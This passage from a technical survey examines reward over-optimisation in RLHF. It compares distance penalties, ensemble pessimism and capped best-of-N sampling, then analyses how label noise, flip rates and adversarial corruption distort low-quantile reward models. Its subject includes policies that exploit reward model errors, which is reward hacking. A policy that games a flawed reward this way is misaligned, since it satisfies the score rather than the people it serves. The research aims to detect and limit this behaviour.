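It is unclear why PET works so far from the reference policy. During fine-tuning it corrects only the errors that best-of-64 sampling can find, at a divergence of about 3.2 nats, and its guarantee covers only best-of-n policies. Reinforcement learning diverges more for the same amount of optimisation, but 114 nats is still far more than 3.2. The lowered scores must have generalised to responses that PET never sampled, and the theory does not guarantee this for another task or a larger policy.

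### Penalties for distance

A third approach measures unfamiliarity directly. The penalty that Yu and colleagues subtracted in the GSM8K test described earlier, which they call "caution", comes from a second network. That network learns to reproduce one of the reward model's hidden layers. They train this predictor on responses sampled from the language model itself, without any human labels. It should do well on responses of the kind it has seen and badly on strange ones, so its error serves as the penalty:

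r(x, y) − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖².

The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K training problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512 on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
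| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Subtracting the penalty helped on every benchmark, but a penalty of fixed weight only slows the damage from a bad reward model and does not fix the model. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked better than using the combined score. On BigBench-Hard, selecting by the combined score also led to over-optimisation, with accuracy falling from a peak of 18.5 per cent to 11.0 per cent.

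Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The solution lacked the required answer line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The response that replaced another top-ranked one was short, correct and in the right format. The penalty favours typical responses, which could do harm on tasks where the best answers look unusual.

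The predictor must also not reproduce the reward model's features too well. Larger predictors had about half the error of the smaller ones on these features, yet gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78 to 80 per cent, compared with 81 to 82). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become good enough to reproduce the features of strange responses too, which removes the signal. When they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy was at most 74.9 per cent. The method therefore depends on how the reward model's features represent similarity between responses.

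Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance in a different space. They train the reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a short code that keeps what is needed to predict preferences and discards the rest. If the codes of ordinary responses have mean m and covariance matrix S, the distance of a new code h is

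√( (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m) ).

The method measures how far a response is from ordinary ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step of a given length as larger in directions where ordinary responses vary little. Over-optimised responses appear as outliers by this measure, and the method penalises the policy for producing them. As with caution, the penalty does not estimate how much raters disagree. It would also miss any strange feature that the compression had discarded.

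### A cap on the policy

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward model's scores and changes how the developer selects a response. It begins by showing that best-of-N can choose badly even when the reward model is accurate on average. Let ε² be the model's mean squared error over reference responses. All of that error could come from a few responses with a total probability of 1/N, each over-rated by ε√N, since ε²N · 1/N = ε². Best-of-N has a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them, and it would then select that response over another that was truly better by almost ε√N.

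More candidates also make it likelier that a good response is among them. Suppose a good policy produces its typical responses C times as often as the reference policy does, on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss of best-of-N is then at most

C/N + ε√N.

For C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this is lowest near N = 217, at 0.22, and rises to 1.0, the whole range of the reward, at N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow with √N in the worst case, and that no method can guarantee a loss below ε√C/4, which is 0.01 here.

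Their alternative matches that limit up to a constant. It replaces the exponential in the optimal policy with a straight line:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exact optimum when the penalty on the policy is the χ² divergence, which averages the squared change in relative probability, instead of the KL divergence. To sample from it, the method draws N responses and computes λ(x) from their scores. It then draws more responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first that it accepts.

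The linear formula limits how much a mistaken score can raise the probability of a rare response. Suppose a response has probability one in a million under the reference policy and scores 1 point above all the others, which have equal scores. At β = 0.05, the exponential formula multiplies its weight by e²⁰, so the policy produces it 99.8 per cent of the time. The linear formula makes it 21 times as likely as under the reference policy, or about one in 48,000.

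Once β is fixed, a larger N cannot push the loss above its guaranteed level. In tests on GSM8K with several language models, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy kept rising or levelled off. But the ideal β depends on C and ε, which a developer does not know, and small values of β require many samples. Xu and colleagues tried the method with 64 samples instead of the 8,192 used in the original work. They got a low win rate and left the method out of their comparison, noting that 64 samples were probably too few for a fair test.

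The cap applies whether a high score is mistaken or deserved, so it would limit the rare response in the example just as much if that response were truly excellent. Yu and colleagues make this criticism and observe that the method seldom beats best-of-N when N is well chosen. Their own penalty varies with the response, and its peak accuracy on GSM8K was 3.3 points higher than that of the plain reward.

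### The methods beside the lower quantile

The table compares these methods with a reward model trained on a single low τ. "Disagreement" means judgement spread.

| Method | Does it respond to unfamiliarity? | Does it respond to disagreement? | Extra data or compute | Test against a gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quantile | Only if predicted spread happens to grow | Yes | Individual ratings, ideally several per response | None for a single skewed loss |
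| Ensemble minimum, or mean minus variance | Yes, except where all members make the same error | Only through noise in limited data | Three to five reward models, or one with several heads | Yes, with best-of-N and PPO (Coste and colleagues) |
| Adversarial reward with imitation loss | Yes, by favouring responses in the data | No | One extra term in the loss | Film reviews, where it did worse than direct preference optimisation (Xu and colleagues) |
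| PET | Yes, where its samples or their generalisation reach | No | 64 samples per prompt during fine-tuning | Film reviews; a language model judged the summaries |
| Caution | Yes | No | Unlabelled responses and a small second network | Correct answers, best-of-N only |
| Inference-time pessimism | Indirectly, by capping the rise of any response | No | Up to thousands of samples per prompt | Correct answers, by sampling only |

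## What does preference noise do to the lower quantile?

A low quantile depends on the least favourable judgements of a response. If those judgements are mistakes, the score falls for reasons unrelated to quality. Mistakes affect a mean less because those in opposite directions cancel. The error in the low quantile depends on how common mistakes are and whether they make the response look better or worse.

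### How often judges disagree

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different verdicts (one response, the other, or a tie) 50.1 per cent of the time. On 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these. Jha treats that figure as a floor because these are the easier comparisons.

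People also disagree with themselves. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. Suppose each person has a settled preference and reports the opposite with probability ε, the flip rate, independently on each occasion. Two reports then differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and setting this to 0.32 gives ε = 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.15 for comparisons where the person first called one response much better, and 0.29 where they first called it only slightly better. These estimates are too high if some people changed their answer to a tie rather than to the other response.

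Figures from other datasets are similar. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators working without AI tools matched the gold labels 76 to 81 per cent of the time. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 per cent of 8,000 UltraFeedback labels, though either the model or the label could be wrong in each case. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI annotators disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of safety labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software that flags suspicious labels to estimate noise in public datasets, and its estimates had the widest range, from a minor share of labels to nearly 50 per cent.

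Some data look much cleaner. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa weights disagreements by their squared size, so it falls little when two raters differ only on whether a preference is slight or strong. An audit of the same data in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compared one annotator's choice with the others' wherever the others agreed on the winner. That annotator chose the same winner every time the others' preference was strong, and about 96 per cent of the time when it was weak. A flip rate of 0.2 is still plausible for ordinary comparisons, but the rate varies with the data.

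### Reversed labels

If a response truly wins with probability p, and flips are equally likely for every pair, the recorded win probability is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This never exceeds 1 − ε. A predictor trained with the pinball loss on 0/1 labels outputs 1 only if q exceeds 1 − τ. Once τ is at most ε, it outputs 0 for every pair, even where all judges prefer the first response. With a larger τ, a prediction of 1 requires

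p > (1 − τ − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The table shows what this means at τ = 0.3.

| Flip rate ε | Highest recorded win rate | True win rate needed | Bradley–Terry margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 83% | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 70% | impossible | impossible |

Label flips can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier comparison with three baselines, the divisive response ranked above the steady one at τ = 0.3. At ε = 0.2, the divisive response's recorded win rate against the two better baselines drops from 80 to 68 per cent, just under the 70 it needs to pass them. The steady response's recorded win rate against the two baselines it always beats is 80 per cent, so it still passes them and now ranks first. The noise lowers the effective level from τ = 0.3 to (τ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), or 0.17. At τ = 0.1, neither response passes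 any baseline.

A developer who knows ε can adjust the pass mark. To apply τ = 0.1 to the true preferences when ε = 0.2, the developer uses the level ε + (1 − 2ε)τ = 0.26 on the recorded preferences, so a response must win more than 74 per cent of the recorded comparisons. Even a perfect response is expected to win only 80 per cent of them, so putting it two standard errors above the pass mark takes about 210 comparisons with each baseline, rather than the 36 needed with clean labels.

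Ordinary Bradley–Terry training is more robust. For ε below one half, q rises with p, so flips shrink the margins but keep the order of the win probabilities. At ε = 0.2, a pair with a true win rate of 90 per cent gets a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.20, and no pair gets more than 1.39. The asymmetric Laplace win probability also rises with the margin, so flips compress its margins too instead of collapsing them. Compression doesn't change which response best-of-N selects, and a lower β compensates for it in a trained policy. This fits the results of Aouad and colleagues, who found that gold reward kept growing with noisy labels.

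### A veto for low raters

Scalar ratings avoid the 0/1 collapse but have a lopsided weakness of their own. Suppose a share ε of the ratings is careless or hostile and sits at the bottom of the scale, while the honest ratings have distribution function F. If ε is at least τ, the τ-quantile is the bottom of the scale whatever the honest raters think. If ε is smaller, the quantile lands where

F = (τ − ε)/(1 − ε).

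If the spurious ratings sit at the top instead, it lands where F = τ/(1 − ε).

At τ = 0.1, if 5% of ratings are spuriously low (ε = 0.05), the score falls from the 0.1-quantile of the honest ratings to about the 0.053-quantile. The same share of spuriously high ratings raises it only to the 0.105-quantile. If the honest ratings are normal, the low ratings reduce the score by 0.34 standard deviations, while the high ratings increase it by 0.03. With spuriously low ratings at ε = 0.09, the score falls by a full standard deviation, and at ε = 0.1 it drops to the bottom of the rating scale.

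The pinball loss is thus robust to inflated ratings, but it lets one rater in ten veto a response. A hostile group that supplies only 1 per cent of all ratings can still veto responses on one topic, because it can easily supply 10 per cent of the ratings on that topic.

The direction of annotators' errors depends on the question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. If the consistent annotators are right, the inconsistent ones' ratings are too favourable on a scale where a high score means safe. A low quantile should depend on those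 ratings less than a mean does, so the skew of the loss would help here.

Strict raters can distort the low quantile even when they are careful. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that people who agree on which of two responses is better may still score them inconsistently. If one rater in ten marks everything 2 points lower, those raters largely determine every 0.1-quantile. This does no harm if they rate every response to a prompt, because all the quantiles fall together, but if they rate only some, the low quantile partly ranks responses by who rated them.

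This problem mostly doesn't affect comparisons, because one person judges both responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) added either systematic shifts or random labels to the graded preferences in HelpSteer2 before training reward models on them. With systematic shifts, average accuracy on RewardBench was between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent without noise. Random labels lowered it steadily.

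### Sampling error

Even when ratings are honest, a quantile estimated from a sample of them has sampling error, and the error is larger in the tail because few ratings fall there. The sampling variance is τ(1 − τ)/(n·g²), where n is the number of ratings and g is their density at the quantile. For normally distributed ratings, this is 1.6 times the variance of the mean at τ = 0.5, 2.9 times at τ = 0.1 and 14 times at τ = 0.01.

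Optimisation then exploits the larger errors. Suppose a developer picks the best of 100 responses whose true means have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each response has 25 ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error is 0.2 points for each estimated mean and about 0.34 for each estimated 0.1-quantile. Choosing by the mean captures 83 per cent of the gain that perfect scores would give, while choosing by the quantile captures only 66 per cent. The quantile has no offsetting benefit here, because the responses are all equally contested.

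Selecting the response with the highest estimated 0.1-quantile can cancel the pessimism. Suppose 100 responses have the same mean and the same spread s, so that each true 0.1-quantile is 1.28s below the mean. With n ratings per response, the largest of the 100 estimation errors averages 2.51 × 1.71 × s/√n. For n = 11 this is about 1.28s, so the selected response's estimated 0.1-quantile is about as high as its mean. It was selected because the people who would have disliked it were not among its raters. For n = 100, the selected response's estimate is 0.85s below the mean, so about two-thirds of the penalty remains.

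Pooling similar responses reduces this error. When there are few similar responses to pool, penalizing disagreement among separately trained models would lower some of the scores that are high by chance. This may be why the conservative ensembles of Coste and colleagues helped most when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

### Hard to judge, or bad?

Even with unlimited ratings, momentary errors lower the quantile. Errors that are as likely to be positive as negative leave the mean unchanged but widen the distribution, which pushes the lower tail down. The same problem arises in econometrics. *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable* (2026) credits Hausman with showing in 2001 that errors in the outcome can seriously bias quantile regression when the spread of outcomes varies from case to case.

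Suppose two responses both have a mean rating of 3, and people's settled opinions of each have a standard deviation of 0.6. One response is easy to judge, so momentary noise in its ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The other is a long technical answer, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. The recorded ratings then have standard deviations of 0.63 and 1.0, so the 0.1-quantiles are 2.19 and 1.72. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy produces the easy response about ten times as often as the hard one, although people think equally well of both.

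The noise can be large. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, who scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They looked at 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a stable preference. In 14 others, people seemed to form a view on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

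Penalising disagreement makes sense if people disagree most where the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the expected reward error is bounded by a function that rises with both model uncertainty and annotator disagreement. In its experiments, discounting rewards for uncertainty and disagreement reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent. But the annotators were simulated, so the result cannot show whether real people disagree most where the reward is wrong.

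The evidence from human data is mixed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a correlation between reward model scores and average human scores of 0.33 over all responses and close to zero in one subset of the most disputed ones. That fits the assumption, but disputed responses tend to have middling averages, and this narrower range would lower the correlation anyway. In Jha's data, the expert and crowd verdicts differed about as often when the two models being compared were far apart in quality (51 per cent) as when they were close (48 per cent), so disagreement was a poor guide to how different the responses were.

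A policy trained on a low quantile would learn to avoid whatever raters find difficult, which includes bad work but also correct work, such as a valid proof that half the raters cannot follow.

### A simulation with misreported answers

Song and colleagues simulated how wrong labels affect binary quantile regression. For each setting, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Each answer came from a latent quantity with an intercept of 0, slopes of 1 and -0.5 on two features, and asymmetric Laplace noise. They then changed some true yeses to noes and some true noes to yeses, and fitted the model with and without a correction that estimates both error rates. The table shows the average estimate of the first slope and how often the 95 per cent interval contained its true value of 1.

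| Yeses lost / noes lost | τ | Slope, uncorrected | Slope, corrected | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 20% | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 44% | 100% |
| 40% / 20% | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0% | 99% |
| 20% / 10% | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 72% | 100% |
| 20% / 10% | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 60% | 100% |

Under heavy misreporting, the correction recovered much of the slope at the median but little at τ = 0.1. The intercept estimate at τ = 0.1 was worse. Under heavy misreporting it averaged −15.1 without the correction and −12.3 with it, and under mild misreporting the correction moved the average further from zero, from −9.5 to −13.4. The corrected intervals still contained zero at least 99 per cent of the time, so they must have been very wide. At τ = 0.1 the assumed noise has a long upper tail, and a large change in the latent quantity barely changes the chance of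 a yes.

This would harm a reward model less than it harms the survey analyst, because an intercept shared by all responses has no effect on a policy and the two slopes shrank roughly in proportion. In the uncorrected fits at τ = 0.1 with heavy misreporting, the slopes averaged 0.44 and −0.25, against true values of 1 and −0.5. So on average, the wrong labels mostly compressed the scores, much as flipped labels compress Bradley–Terry margins.

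Conditions favoured the correction because the noise had exactly the assumed shape, the error rates were the same for everyone, and the model began with informative estimates of those rates, as if from a validation sample of 30. Song and colleagues also applied it to real data, reports of spousal violence by 20,115 women in India. The estimated share of true cases that went unreported was 75 per cent at τ = 0.25, 62 per cent at τ = 0.5 and 46 per cent at τ = 0.75. The number of women who concealed violence cannot vary with the quantile an analyst chooses, so the estimates must depend heavily on the assumed noise.

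### Correcting for a known flip rate

For comparisons there is a simpler remedy if the flip rate is known. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the Bradley–Terry loss when the recorded winner leads by a margin m. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a debiased version in 2024:

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the intended label, because the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and the coefficients of ℓ(m) sum to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which the division removes. The same correction works for the pinball loss on 0/1 labels and returns the pass mark to 1 − τ.

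The correction makes training unstable. At ε = 0.2 the two terms have weights of 1.33 and −0.33, and at ε = 0.45 they have weights of 5.5 and −4.5, so chance fluctuations in the labels affect the loss far more. The loss also has no lower limit, since −ℓ(−m) keeps falling as m grows. A network that can memorise individual comparisons will therefore keep widening their margins.

The correction assumes that every pair has the same flip rate ε, and that ε is below one half. If a developer assumes a rate of 0.2 when the real rate is 0.1, a pair with a true win rate of 95 per cent has a recorded rate of 86 per cent and a corrected rate of 110 per cent. The best margin for that pair is then infinite. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) avoids impossible probabilities by fitting the formula for the recorded rate q directly. It estimates ε on comparisons held out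 from training, because estimates from the training data are too low. It still cannot identify flip rates above one half, because replacing ε with 1 − ε and reversing every true preference leaves q the same.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares several corrected losses on reward models with 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels deliberately reversed. Such tests show how a loss handles artificial flips, but they don't test whether people's mistakes resemble those flips.

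The correction can remove the minority that a low quantile is meant to protect. Suppose no judge makes a mistake, and 20 per cent sincerely dislike a response that the rest prefer. A developer who assumes ε = 0.2 will correct the response's 80 per cent win rate to 100 per cent and conclude that everyone likes it. Without the correction, however, mistakes count as dissent.

### Flip rates that vary between pairs

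A constant rate is unrealistic, as the retest figures for strong and slight preferences suggest. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate depend on the pair. A small logistic model predicts it from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the policy, and the policy's own margin between them. Training then minimises

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

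with a separate ε for each pair, and alternates between updating the flip model and the policy. Pairs with ε near one half have almost no influence. Above one half, the gradient reverses and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label.

With 40 per cent of UltraFeedback labels reversed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way predicted clean preferences with 78.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.0 per cent for direct preference optimisation and 64.0 per cent for the debiased loss. Its accuracy was almost the same with only 20 per cent of labels reversed (78.8 per cent), which is suspicious. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to reverse using a logistic model with the same kind of features as the learner's, and reversed every pair whose score passed a threshold. They restricted the learner to length features so that it could not match the simulated process exactly,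 but errors that follow a simple rule are still much easier to correct than errors that depend on a rater's mood.

Their guarantee that the method recovers the clean solution assumes accurate flip rates, which can't be determined from recorded comparisons alone. A recorded win rate of 70 per cent could come from a true rate of 70 per cent with no flips, 90 per cent with ε = 0.25, or 100 per cent with ε = 0.3. At τ = 0.2, the response fails in the first case and passes in the other two. Telling these cases apart requires using the response's features, but a response that is long and hard to read may attract both more mistakes and more real dislike.

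Detectors of individual flipped labels are still fairly weak. After 20 per cent of the labels had been reversed, the detector in *PLC-DPO* gave a reversed label a higher flip probability than an unaltered one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Errors already in the data may explain part of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

### Asking again

Collecting several judgements of the same comparison provides information that reweighting single labels cannot. If mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three judges lowers a flip rate of 0.2 to 0.10, and a majority vote of five lowers it to 0.06. But majority voting also discards sincere dissent, a drawback it shares with the debiased loss.

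Asking the same person twice is more useful, because it separates momentary noise from disagreement between people. Half the average squared difference between a person's two ratings estimates the variance of the noise. Subtracting that from the total variance leaves the variance of settled opinions. In the example with the long technical answer, the developer would recover a standard deviation of 0.6 for both responses and lower both scores by 0.77, removing the unfair penalty. The method assumes that people do not remember their first rating, that their opinions do not change between ratings, and that the shape of the distribution is known well enough to turn a variance into a quantile. It also misses stable misunderstandings. As Ghafouri and colleagues observe, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

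Few datasets allow any of this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one that has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, but ten are too few to sample the lowest tenth of opinion reliably. AI judges are a cheap substitute for human annotators, but so far a poor one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a model's scores with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. AI judges also add noise, and the three that Jha tested reversed their verdict on 24 to 45 per cent of comparisons when the two responses swapped places.

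### Tail risk under deliberate corruption

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a harsher case than random mistakes, in which an adversary corrupts the labels. In each round, the learner acts and a judge compares the result with a fixed reference. The adversary sees each label and may reverse up to C of them over K rounds. The learner's objective is to maximise the lower-tail mean of its outcomes at level α. To limit the adversary's influence, the method gives less weight to comparisons about which the current reward estimate is most uncertain, and it sets each weight before receiving the label.

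Up to constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the total shortfall from the best policy is at most

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d · C/(κ · α),

where d is the number of reward features and κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into win probabilities. Moving from the ordinary average (α = 1) to the worst tenth (α = 0.1) multiplies the first term by 3.2 and the cost of corruption by 10. The lower-tail mean can give a single bad outcome up to 1/α times its normal weight, so an error in the reward of that outcome counts up to 1/α times as much. The tail here consists of outcomes, not of judges' opinions, but a low quantile of ratings is exposed for a similar reason, since few ratings determine it.

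The guarantee is useful only when reversals are rare. If an adversary reverses a fixed 20 per cent of labels, C grows in proportion to K and the shortfall per round never shrinks. With α = 0.1, a single feature and rewards between −1 and 1, the second term is about 10 per round, five times the range of the reward. Random flips at a known rate are less harmful, because the learner can build them into the win-probability function.

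Ni and Lai also assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner is given the win-probability function and an upper bound on C. In simulations with four kinds of attack, weighting the comparisons gave a smaller shortfall than the same method without weights. But the learner in this setting is cautious about outcomes and optimistic about the reward. It acts on the most favourable reward that fits the data, because the next comparisons will reveal a mistake. A policy trained against a frozen reward model has no new comparisons to correct it.
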